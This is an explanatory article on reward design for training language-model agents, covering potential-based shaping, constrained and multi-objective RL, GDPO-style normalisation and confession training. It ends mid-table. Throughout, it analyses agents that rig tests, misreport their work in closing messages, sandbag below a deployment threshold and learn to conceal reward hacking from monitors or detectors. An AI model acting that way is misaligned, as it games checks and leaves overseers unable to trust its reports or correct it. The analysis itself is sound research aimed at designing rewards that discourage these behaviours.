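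The other condition is that the potential must be zero when the job ends. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that the agent's choices affect which state it ends in, so any potential left there is an extra reward for ending in that state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a designer who trains a model to estimate the potential must explicitly set the final value to zero, because learning won't necessarily produce it. Progress is a natural choice of potential, but it is usually highest when the job ends, which violates this condition.

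For a language-model agent, this second condition is nearly the only restriction on which bonuses the designer can use. If the agent's state is all the text so far, no state occurs twice, and the designer can write any bonus as a change in potential by defining $\Phi$ as the total of the bonuses given up to that point. The 0.2 for each test written also fits the formula, and it goes wrong only because the designer doesn't subtract the 2 points at the end.

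### What an unchanged ranking leaves unsettled

In the billing job, the script passes 5 percentage points more often than the hand edit when the agent runs the full suite after either. A potential-based bonus adds the same constant to both averages, so the script stays 5 points ahead whatever the potential, even if the designer would prefer the hand edit. No potential would change the reporting gap in the template job either, where a false claim that nobody checked earned 0.30 more than doing the review.

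Shaping that preserves the best policy therefore can't make that policy better or worse. If the original reward favours the wrong balance of effort, risk-taking and honesty, the shaped reward favours it too.

To change the balance, the designer has to add a bonus that the agent keeps, which makes a new reward. Giving the bonus only once for each achievement is safer than giving it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which episodes score best. Suppose the agent has enough tokens left to write a test or look for a second faulty function, but not both, and the search would raise its chance of passing by 15 percentage points. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for a test makes writing the test the better choice. The designer may want that if the company will use the test for years. But the bonus needs the same scrutiny as any other part of the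 reward, including a check on whether more testing makes the script more attractive to the agent.

### When training stops short of the best policy

These arguments compare policies by their average reward and leave out how training finds them. In practice training stops early, so a bonus that doesn't change the best policy can still change which policy the agent ends up with. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines algorithms that keep a running estimate of the future reward from each action. It shows that an agent that gets potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential acts as a first guess, which can speed up or slow down learning but doesn't change the policy the agent reaches with enough experience.

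Such a bonus has no effect on basic GRPO, because it adds the same constant to every episode's reward and the constant cancels out of the advantages. It can help only if training credits each step with the reward that comes after it. Without discounting, a step taken from state $s$ is then credited with the episode's final reward minus $\Phi(s)$. If $\Phi(s)$ estimates the chance of passing, a failure counts as −0.9 for a step taken when a pass looked 90% likely, but only −0.1 for a step taken when a pass looked 10% likely. The average update stays the same, but the bonus can reduce the noise in credit assignment.

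A penalty for drifting from a reference model also keeps training from reaching the best policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use "shaping" in the wide sense and show that, with such a penalty, a designer can serve the user better by setting rewards that differ from the user's own values. In their example, a model starts out giving a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user gets 1.23 on average. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the user's average to 1.69.

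Both sets of rewards rank the answers the same way, and the exaggeration only helps move the model away from its earlier behaviour. A potential-based bonus couldn't do this, because it adds the same constant to every answer, which leaves the result unchanged even with the drift penalty. The best reward within a fixed range gives the maximum to every answer whose value is above a cut-off and zero to every answer below it. The cut-off equals the average value the user ends up getting. In tests that steered already trained models as they generated text, GPT-4 judged the method's answers at least as good as those of the alternatives more than 66% of the time.

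When an agent makes several decisions, though, exaggerating the reward strengthens every incentive the reward creates. If the designer triples the reward for passing the hidden tests and leaves the drift penalty unchanged, the agent's incentive to run the suite triples, and so does its incentive to use the script whenever the script passes more often.

### Paying language-model agents for progress

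Several recent methods have a language model write the bonuses. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues for putting the model's output into a potential, because other step-by-step rewards can change the best policy when the model misjudges the task. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) has the model divide a task into subtasks and define a measure of progress for each, and also claims that the resulting bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses made learning only marginally faster than ordinary bonuses did, although they were much less sensitive to scaling.

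In two of the larger experiments with language-model agents, the guarantee no longer holds. For *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 long computer tasks, such as assembling a clean database from months of messy sales records. A program first generates the correct result and then corrupts the input files, so it can compare the agent's files with the correct result after every turn. The potential is the weighted share of the work that is correct, from 0 to 1, and a stage gets no more credit than the stages it depends on.

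Long tasks make pass/fail training wasteful. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. In one such group, two attempts submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. All eight scored zero. A bonus that satisfied the theorem would not help here, because it would still give every failure the same total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gave up the guarantee for the same reason. Hu and colleagues let the agent keep a quarter of its final potential:

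$$R = \text{(1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0)} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

They acknowledge that this "deliberately changes the objective". An attempt that passes earns 1.25, while one that fails earns at most 0.25. But an agent that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. An agent that passes 10% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing usable averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 60% of the work right earns 0.15. The bonus thus makes a long shot less attractive than dependable partial work, just as partial credit did for the agent that could hide a bug's symptom. However, an agent that passes more than 20% of the time always earns more on average than one that never passes.

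Hu and colleagues compared three rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model, using scores on computing and mathematics tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

| Training reward | Average score per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass/fail only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Pass/fail plus changes in progress | 0.29 | 11% |
| Pass/fail plus the level of progress, paid every turn | 0.29 | 6% |

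The last reward gives the agent credit again each turn for work it has already done, much like the bonus for rewriting a test. It led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of room before the agent submitted anything. Rewarding changes in progress looks better, but the averages imply a test set of 18 tasks, so the difference between 6% and 11% is a single task. The comparison is better evidence that pass/fail training achieved almost nothing here than that one progress reward beats the other.

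None of the three rewards addresses the conflicts between decisions. The potential depends only on the files, so the agent loses progress reward if it destroys finished work. But two attempts that end with the same files earn the same progress reward, even if one took more risks.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had to estimate progress because their agent works on websites where no program can supply the right intermediate steps. A large language model checks which subgoals each recorded attempt reached, and a second model is trained on those labels to predict progress at every step. The agent's bonus is proportional to the change in predicted progress. A 12-billion-parameter model completed about 31% of the test tasks before this training and 43.0% after it, compared with about 35% when trained without the progress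 bonus. The share of attempts that got stuck midway fell from about 33% before reinforcement learning to about 21% after it.

The method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its formula omits the discount factor, and predicted progress approaches 1 at the end of a successful attempt instead of returning to zero. The method also departs from the theorem in how it computes advantages, because it compares each step's reward with the forecast of a separate value network trained to predict only success. If that network had been trained on the shaped reward, its forecast would have included the bonus and cancelled it out. Instead, the bonus stays in the advantage, so the agent has a lasting incentive to reach states with high predicted progress, even if they don't lead to success.

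Wang and colleagues say they favour learnability over the strict guarantee, and on their tasks the gain is large. But their design could reward overclaiming in a coding agent, whose state includes its own messages. If the progress model raises its estimate when the agent writes "all templates reviewed", the agent earns a bonus for writing that sentence. The agent could keep the bonus under this formula, whereas a potential that returned to zero at the end of the episode would cancel it.

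## Do multi-objective methods remove the trade-offs?

A potential-based bonus doesn't change the balance that the original reward sets between effort, risk-taking and honesty. Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets the designer adjust that balance directly. The designer scores each goal separately, so each episode produces a *vector* (a list) of rewards, and then chooses a rule for trading the scores against each other.

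Suppose the script in the billing job corrupts untested files in 10% of runs, while the hand edit never does. The pass rates and the cost of running the full test suite are the same as before.

| Policy | Passes the hidden tests | Leaves files intact | Tokens for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edit, with suite | 85% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Hand edit, no suite | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Script, with suite | 90% | 90% | 2,000 |
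| Script, no suite | 60% | 90% | 0 |

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy improves on it in one objective without losing in another. Using the script without the suite is not Pareto-optimal, because the hand edit without the suite passes more often, does less damage and uses no more tokens. The other three policies are Pareto-optimal and form the *Pareto front*. An agent that always runs the suite can raise its pass rate by 5 percentage points by switching to the script, but it then corrupts files in 10% of jobs. Scoring the objectives separately makes this trade-off visible but doesn't create a policy that passes 90% of the time and does no damage.

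### Weighted sums and their blind spot

*Scalarisation* turns the vector back into one number, usually with a weighted sum. If a pass is worth 1 and intact files are worth $w$, the agent does best with the hand edit when $w$ is above 0.5 and with the script when it is below.

Some Pareto-optimal policies are out of reach of every set of weights. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this happens where the Pareto front curves inwards. Suppose the designer scores how much of a repair the agent completes and how much of its work the closing message documents, each from 0 to 1. An agent that uses all its tokens on the repair scores (1, 0), and one that uses them all on the message scores (0, 1). An agent that divides its tokens loses a little by switching between the two and scores (0.45, 0.45). With weight $w$ on the repair and $1-w$ on the message, the totals are

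$$w \;\text{ (repair only)}, \qquad 0.45 \;\text{ (both)}, \qquad 1-w \;\text{ (message only)}$$

At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is always 0.5 or more, so no weights select the agent that does both, even though it may be the only one the designer wants.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer is averaging. An agent that flips a coin before each job to decide whether to do only the repair or only the message averages (0.5, 0.5). Both averages are higher than those of the agent that does both tasks, but the coin-flipping agent never delivers a documented repair. The designer's utility might be the smaller of the two scores.

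| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the averages | Average utility per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both, in every job | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin flip between the extremes | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Utility of the averages suits a designer who cares about totals over many jobs, such as the average amount of damage across a company. Average utility suits a designer who needs each job to be good on both counts. That designer can reward each episode with the smaller of its two scores. This reward is still one number per episode but, unlike the weighted sum, it selects the agent that does both.

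Weights also work poorly for the designer who cares about averages. At equal weights, both extremes and every random mixture of them earn 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor an even mixture. At a weight of 0.51 on the repair, the best policy never writes the message, and at 0.49 it never does the repair. A small change in the weights can switch the agent from one extreme to the other.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

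A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable rate of false reports than to say how many passes one false report is worth. *Constrained reinforcement learning* accepts the goal in that form. Let $S(\pi)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$, $M(\pi)$ its rate of misreporting and $d$ the limit. The standard method attaches a price $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to breaking the limit:

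$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; S(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(M(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

Training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ fixed, it scores each episode as 1 for a pass, minus $\lambda$ for a false message, and updates the policy. It then compares the misreporting in the latest batch with the limit and changes the price, using a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(M - d)\bigr)$$

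The table shows an invented run with a limit of 5% and $\eta = 1$.

| Round | Price of a false message | Misreporting in the batch | Price in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3% | 0.78 |

In round 3, an episode that passes the tests and ends with a false message scores 0.3, and the update uses that one number, as in ordinary training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the policy update as optimising a linear combination of the reward and the constraints. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same link in reverse, since a fixed penalty on length is a Lagrange multiplier that stays constant.

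So constrained training automates the search for an exchange rate between objectives. Unlike a fixed reward, it adjusts the penalty for misreporting based on how often the agent misreports across a whole batch, so it can pursue a limit on the rate of misreporting.

A limit on violations still allows an agent to commit them up to that limit. Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid while stepping on lava, or letting its battery run low, at most 1% of the time. With their version of the method, the multipliers adjusted so that violations rose towards the 1% limit, because taking more risks helped the agent reach its goal. A coding agent with a 5% limit on misreporting has the same reason to misreport up to that limit. Since every false message carries the same penalty $\lambda$, the agent does best to misreport on the jobs where a false claim gains the most reward.

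Limits on averages can also allow large violations. *The Weakest Link* (2026) considers a limit $d$ on the average cost of the steps in a chain of reasoning. If every other step has zero cost, one step in a chain of length $T$ can have a cost as high as $T \times d$. With 100 steps and a limit of 0.05, a single step can have a cost of 5.

### What happened when researchers trained with limits

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits average answer length. An answer within a budget of 2,000 tokens receives no penalty, and a longer one loses $\lambda$ times the excess, measured as a share of the budget. The method raises $\lambda$ while answers average more than 2,000 tokens and lowers it towards zero when they average less. It also caps $\lambda$. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens exceeds the budget by 100%, so if $\lambda$ were above 1, it would score below zero, which is the score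 of a short wrong answer.

Training with the length limit shortened the answers of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462 across four sets of problems, while its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Training with plain GRPO gave 48.4% accuracy and answers of 3,484 tokens. The limit applied to the average length over the training problems and did not carry over exactly to new ones. Answers averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH problems and 3,976 on the harder AIME problems.

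Training can also fail to meet a limit. In a driving simulator, Girgis and colleagues set a target of keeping the car within the drivable area in 99% of cases. On the benchmark's real scenes, their best method raised compliance from 78.9% to 92.8%, well short of the target. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796, so the method gave up some progress for safety.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to honest reporting: errors that people have trouble noticing. Volunteers had 20 seconds to check a claim about an image, such as whether a boat was wooden. The researchers gave a model's wrong answer about a claim an error score proportional to $1-a$, where $a$ is the proportion of volunteers who judged that claim correctly. They set a limit on the average error score and used a multiplier to scale the penalty. They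 trained three models that take images and text, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on claims that people found hard to check was 44.5% after training on correctness alone, 50.7% with a fixed penalty and 54.2% with an adjustable one. Overall accuracy, in the same order, was 70.0%, 73.6% and 72.8%. The adjustable penalty did best on the hard-to-check claims in all three models, but in two of them it gave lower overall accuracy than a fixed penalty because accuracy on other claims fell.

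A limit of 0.10 worked best in validation. On the test set, the cost after training was between 0.11 and 0.15. If the final runs used that limit, the models never quite met it, and the method worked mainly by raising the penalty. Pang and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it would have cancelled the extra weight on hard-to-check questions.

### Putting the goals in strict order

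A lexicographic ordering avoids exchange rates between goals because the second goal only breaks ties. Training can apply this ordering by improving performance on the first goal until no further gain is possible, then improving performance on the second without losing any on the first. If truthful reporting comes first and passing the tests second, no gain in the pass rate justifies even one more false report.

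Strict ordering that ranks accurate reporting above the pass rate selects an agent that does nothing. That agent can write "I did nothing" and never misreport, while any agent that works on real code will occasionally describe its work wrongly. If the pass rate ranks first instead, the agent accepts any amount of misreporting for the smallest gain in the pass rate. In both cases the second goal rarely affects which policy is selected, because it only breaks ties, and two policies with different habits almost never tie exactly on the first goal.

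A designer can't measure such small differences in training. Telling a misreporting rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, with a difference twice its standard error, would take about 80,000 episodes of each policy. A practical method therefore has to treat nearly equal policies as tied. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the agent can misreport up to one point more often in exchange for a better pass rate. The tolerance is again a limit whose size the designer has to choose.

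### Leaving the choice until deployment

Weights, limits and orderings all require a decision before training starts. The designer can leave that decision to whoever deploys the agent by training it to take the weights as an input. For each training job, the program draws random weights, writes them into the instructions and scores the episode with the same weights. In the billing job, the agent would learn to use the script when intact files are worth less than 0.5 and the hand edit when they are worth more.

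This gives the designer some of the flexibility that Vamplew and colleagues wanted from separate rewards. But training on weighted sums still misses some policies. Even an agent that has practised with every possible pair of weights has no reason to learn the policy that scores (0.45, 0.45), because no pair makes that policy the best.

Another approach, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, credit to a 2023 paper by Ramé and others, trains a separate copy of a model on each reward and then merges the copies. In the simplest version, with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the merged model has

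$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

The user can change $\alpha$ without further training. A model halfway between two others doesn't simply act like one or the other at random. It might divide its effort in every job, which would reach the policy that weighted sums miss, or it might do worse than either original on both goals. If one copy learned to pass tests and the other learned to be honest by doing nothing and admitting it, the formula doesn't ensure that the merged model works like the first and reports like the second. The designer therefore has to test each value of $\alpha$.

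Postponing the choice of weights is useful when users have different priorities, or when the designer wants to see how much of one objective must be given up to gain more of another before choosing. Somebody still has to choose, and it may be a user in a hurry who puts no weight on truthful reporting. A designer who wants to prevent this has to fix the weight on honesty in advance.

### Adding rewards before or after normalising

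Much of the recent work on language models concerns the narrower problem of how GRPO handles a sum of rewards. Liu and colleagues introduced GDPO in January 2026 after noticing that GRPO loses information at this step. Suppose a designer uses two pass/fail rewards, and the training program runs two episodes per task. Each episode's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages below use the sample standard deviation, as the paper does.

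| Totals of the two episodes | GRPO's advantages | GDPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Adding rewards before normalising them can give an episode that meets both goals no more credit for beating a complete failure than an episode that meets only one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the episode that meets both goals gets twice the credit. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

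GDPO preserves less than Liu and colleagues claim. In their example with three episodes, the first two meet one goal and the third meets the other, so every total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three episodes zero advantage, not the nonzero advantages they describe, because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites.

GDPO still gives each episode one number. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) describes the result as "a single scalar per rollout", and *MemCalib* (2026) notes that every token in a response gets the same advantage. A false closing message therefore gets the same credit as the good repair before it.

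GDPO also changes the relative weight of the rewards, which the designer may not intend. Suppose 8 of 16 episodes pass the tests and one ends with a false message. The standard deviation is 0.5 for passing and 0.24 for truthfulness, so after normalisation a false message lowers an episode's score about twice as much as a pass raises it, even if the designer valued them equally. If half the messages were false, the two would count equally. Summing the rewards before normalising keeps the designer's ratio within a group but can lose it between groups. When every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a small secondary reward, as happens with a token penalty.

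### Does normalising separately help?

Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also separates the first two rows of the table, but it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted output.

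In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
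| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures in every row, so it gave better compromises between accuracy and length. But the trade-off remained, because accuracy still fell below its starting point in every row, by almost 7 percentage points for the third model.

Changing the weights did little to correct this. The model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps because short answers are easy to produce. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit on AIME, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting point, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit.

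Researchers who tested GDPO against their own methods found smaller benefits. In *CorrGRPO* (September 2026), Hu, Jing and colleagues used seven rewards to train models to write code, including rewards for speed and for running without errors. Their method sums the rewards, then divides the total by the square root of the sum of the correlations between them. All the episodes in a group share this divisor, so the designer's exchange rates between rewards stay the same within the group.

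| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

(Average share of problems solved at the first attempt, over four sets.)

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO did best throughout, although it gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 in all three rows of the example with two episodes, and so loses the distinctions that GDPO was meant to preserve. This casts some doubt on whether losing them was why GRPO did worse. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the complaint to continuous scores for image captions, where GRPO treats any two captions with the same total alike. But this is correct if the designer means the weights literally, because such a designer is indifferent between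 those captions.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in GDPO. Once a model has nearly mastered one goal, its scores on that goal differ only by noise, which GDPO scales up to the same size as a real difference on another goal. The paper's method gives less weight to a reward whose scores have become uniform. Tool-calling accuracy rose from 33.8% with GDPO to 34.0% with this method for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. The drawback for honesty is that false reports count for less in training as they become rare.

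*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four attempts at normalising rewards separately. None beat a baseline with a single reward that put correctness first. One attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results reflect the implementation as much as separate normalisation itself.

Girgis and colleagues normalised each reward separately and set limits on some goals. If the rewards are summed before normalisation, changing one multiplier also changes the common divisor, and so the strength of every other goal. The team trained models on GSM8K with short answers as the main goal and limits on wrong answers and bad formatting. The table shows the results at 7 billion parameters.

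| Method | Correct answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| Limits, rewards summed first | 73.1% | 120 |
| Limits, rewards normalised separately | 88.7% | 257 |
| Limits, with PPO | 89.1% | 328 |

The more accurate methods also produced longer answers. The comparison mostly shows different trade-offs between accuracy and length, and the limit on wrong answers shifted the balance towards accuracy. PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, was just as accurate without any special normalisation.

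### When the easier reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026) examines what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length | Answers both correct and short |
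|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 tokens | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum of the two rewards | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weighted, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Brevity paid only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

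Under most of these rewards, the model learned to write only a guess. For example, a smaller model trained on the sum was asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. It answered "1" in eight tokens, but the correct answer is 4.

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple model. One kind of response always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one with probability $\eta$. The other aims at the hard reward and earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. In the remaining cases it earns the hard reward alone with probability $\rho$, and otherwise nothing. If each reward is worth 1, the easy response earns more on average by

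$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the gap is only 0.09, but training makes the easy response more likely until the agent always gives it. If the designer values the hard goal at 0.9 and the easy one at 0.1, the easy response is worth 0.19 to them and the hard response 0.83.

In this example the sum used the wrong weights, and a designer could replace them with the true ones. The weighted row shows why that isn't reliable under GRPO. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, brevity counts in full despite its weight of 0.1. In another experiment, the easy reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, which was correct for only about 5% of problems. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of the problems, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time.

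GDPO lets the designer apply weights after normalising each reward, which should keep a small weight small on such problems. The separately normalised method in the table gave both rewards equal weight, so it didn't test this. The failure of the Lagrange multiplier doesn't rule out limits in general, since Girgis and colleagues kept accuracy high by putting a limit on wrong answers.

The last row of the table is a *gated* reward, the same idea that Liu and colleagues used for length. It protects the harder goal because a short wrong answer gets no extra reward. The experiments show that gating is much more robust than weighting to this kind of collapse. They don't show how often the collapse happens in ordinary training, because the secondary rewards were artificial and chosen so that a shortcut existed.

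But gating can be harmful when the secondary goal is honesty. Suppose the coding agent can earn 1 point for passing the hidden tests and 1 for a truthful message.

| Result | Sum of both | Truth counts only after a pass | A pass counts only with a true message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, true message | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Passes, false message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails, true message | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fails, false message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

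If truth counts only after a pass, an agent that has failed earns nothing by admitting it. The gate that keeps brevity from displacing correctness also removes the reward for honesty in the cases where honesty matters most. Reversing the gate, so that a pass counts only if the agent's message is true, restores that reward. However, the designer must be able to recognise false messages, and the change doesn't affect risk-taking unless damage is also scored.

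### Goals that the scores miss

Every method above uses only the scores it receives. If the reward vector has no component for corrupted files, the scores for the script and the hand edit differ only in pass rate, and no weight, limit or ordering can make the comparison account for the damage.

A poor measurement can be more misleading than none. Suppose a designer limits misreporting to 5% of jobs, but the detector catches only a quarter of false messages. Training meets the limit when the detector flags 5% of jobs, even though the agent misreports on 20%. A designer who knows the detection rate can correct for this by tightening the limit to 1.25%. But if the agent learns to evade the detector, the measured rate and the multiplier both fall, and the training record looks the same as if the agent had become honest. Pang and colleagues cite a similar result from Baker and others, in which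 training against a monitor that read the model's reasoning taught agents to conceal their reward hacking.

Smyth and colleagues recommend measuring the accuracy of reports separately from task success. Otherwise, false claims might fall only because the agent completes more tasks, as happened when they required the use of subagents.

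## Does it help to reward each output, or each agent, separately?

A designer who scores the report separately from the task, as Smyth and colleagues recommend, still has to decide what each score should train. The multi-objective methods recombine the scores and apply the result to the whole episode. The designer could instead apply each score to a different part of the agent's output, or assign the task and the report to different agents.

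### A second output with its own reward

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has trained models to follow an answer with a second output, called a *confession*. After answering, the model receives a new instruction to list what a good answer should have achieved, say whether its own answer did so, and note any doubts or judgement calls. A grader scores this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits changes the reward for its answer.

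Suppose a coding agent has tricked the grader of its answer and earned a reward of 1. Its report also earns 1 if the report's grader accepts it. Let $v$ be the chance that the report's grader accepts an honest admission, and $b$ the chance that it accepts a false denial.

| Rule | Agent admits the trick | Agent denies it |
|---|---|---|
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | $v$ | $1 + b$ |
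| The answer keeps its reward | $1 + v$ | $1 + b$ |

Under the rule in the top row, the agent does best by denying the trick, however good the grader is. If the answer keeps its reward, the agent does best by admitting the trick whenever $v > b$.

Barak and colleagues expect $v$ to exceed $b$ even with an imperfect grader. In their example, an agent has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake one, so the reward for the answer favours the fake. The grader that scores the agent's report might accept half of false denials. But an agent that rigged a test can show how it did so, and checking one specific claim is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. If the grader accepts more than half of such admissions, the agent earns more reward on average by admitting the fake than by denying it.

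They tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader scored both the answers and the reports. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, while the reports' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The reports were also accurate about answers that did follow the rule, so the model wasn't confessing every time.

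A miscounted sentence is easy to point out, but an agent can't point out a fault it doesn't know about. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose.

In tests unlike the training tasks, training generally made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had made them miss an objective. One apparent exception was a test of *sandbagging* (doing badly on purpose), which included a warning that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the model made fewer full admissions. The researchers read the reports and found most of the failures borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A grader can check that an answer is wrong much more easily than it can check why the model gave it, so the argument about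 easy verification applies better to actions than to motives.

Merely asking for a second report may achieve little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a prompt to request a separate record alongside the answer, with no special training or reward, and the record mirrored the answer's prose.

### Which tokens should the report's reward affect?

Scoring an agent's work and its report separately doesn't ensure separate incentives. Suppose a coding agent can attempt a real repair, which passes 60% of the time, or rig the tests, which fools the grader 50% of the time. If it rigs the tests, it can easily describe what it did accurately, so its report earns 0.95 on average. If it attempts a real repair, it may be wrong about whether the repair works, so its report earns only 0.70.

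| What the agent does | Reward for the answer | Reward for the report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a real repair | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Rigs the tests | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

If the training program applies the sum of the rewards to every token, as basic GRPO would, the agent has an incentive to rig the tests, because that is easier to report on than attempting the repair. The agent has an incentive to attempt the repair if the answer's tokens get only the answer's reward.

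More accurate credit assignment would not fix this, because the choice of answer does affect the report's score, so an accurate method would credit the answer with the report's reward. The designer has to withhold that credit deliberately. Barak and colleagues describe the two rewards but don't say which tokens each one applies to.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, withhold the credit in this way for stated confidence. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number. The training program computes one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the tokens before the marker. It computes another from the confidence reward and applies it only to the tokens after the marker. If $c$ is the stated confidence, $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the share of right answers in the group, the confidence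 reward is

$$-\left|\,c - \bigl(\lambda \bar r + (1-\lambda)\, r\bigr)\right|$$

Including the group's average makes the target depend less on the luck of one attempt. But this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the model gets a problem right 70% of the time, with no way to tell which attempts are right. The target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one, and the model loses least on average by stating 0.85. If the designer squared the gap between the stated confidence and the target, the best report would be the true 0.70.

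The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 57.4% | 0.372 |
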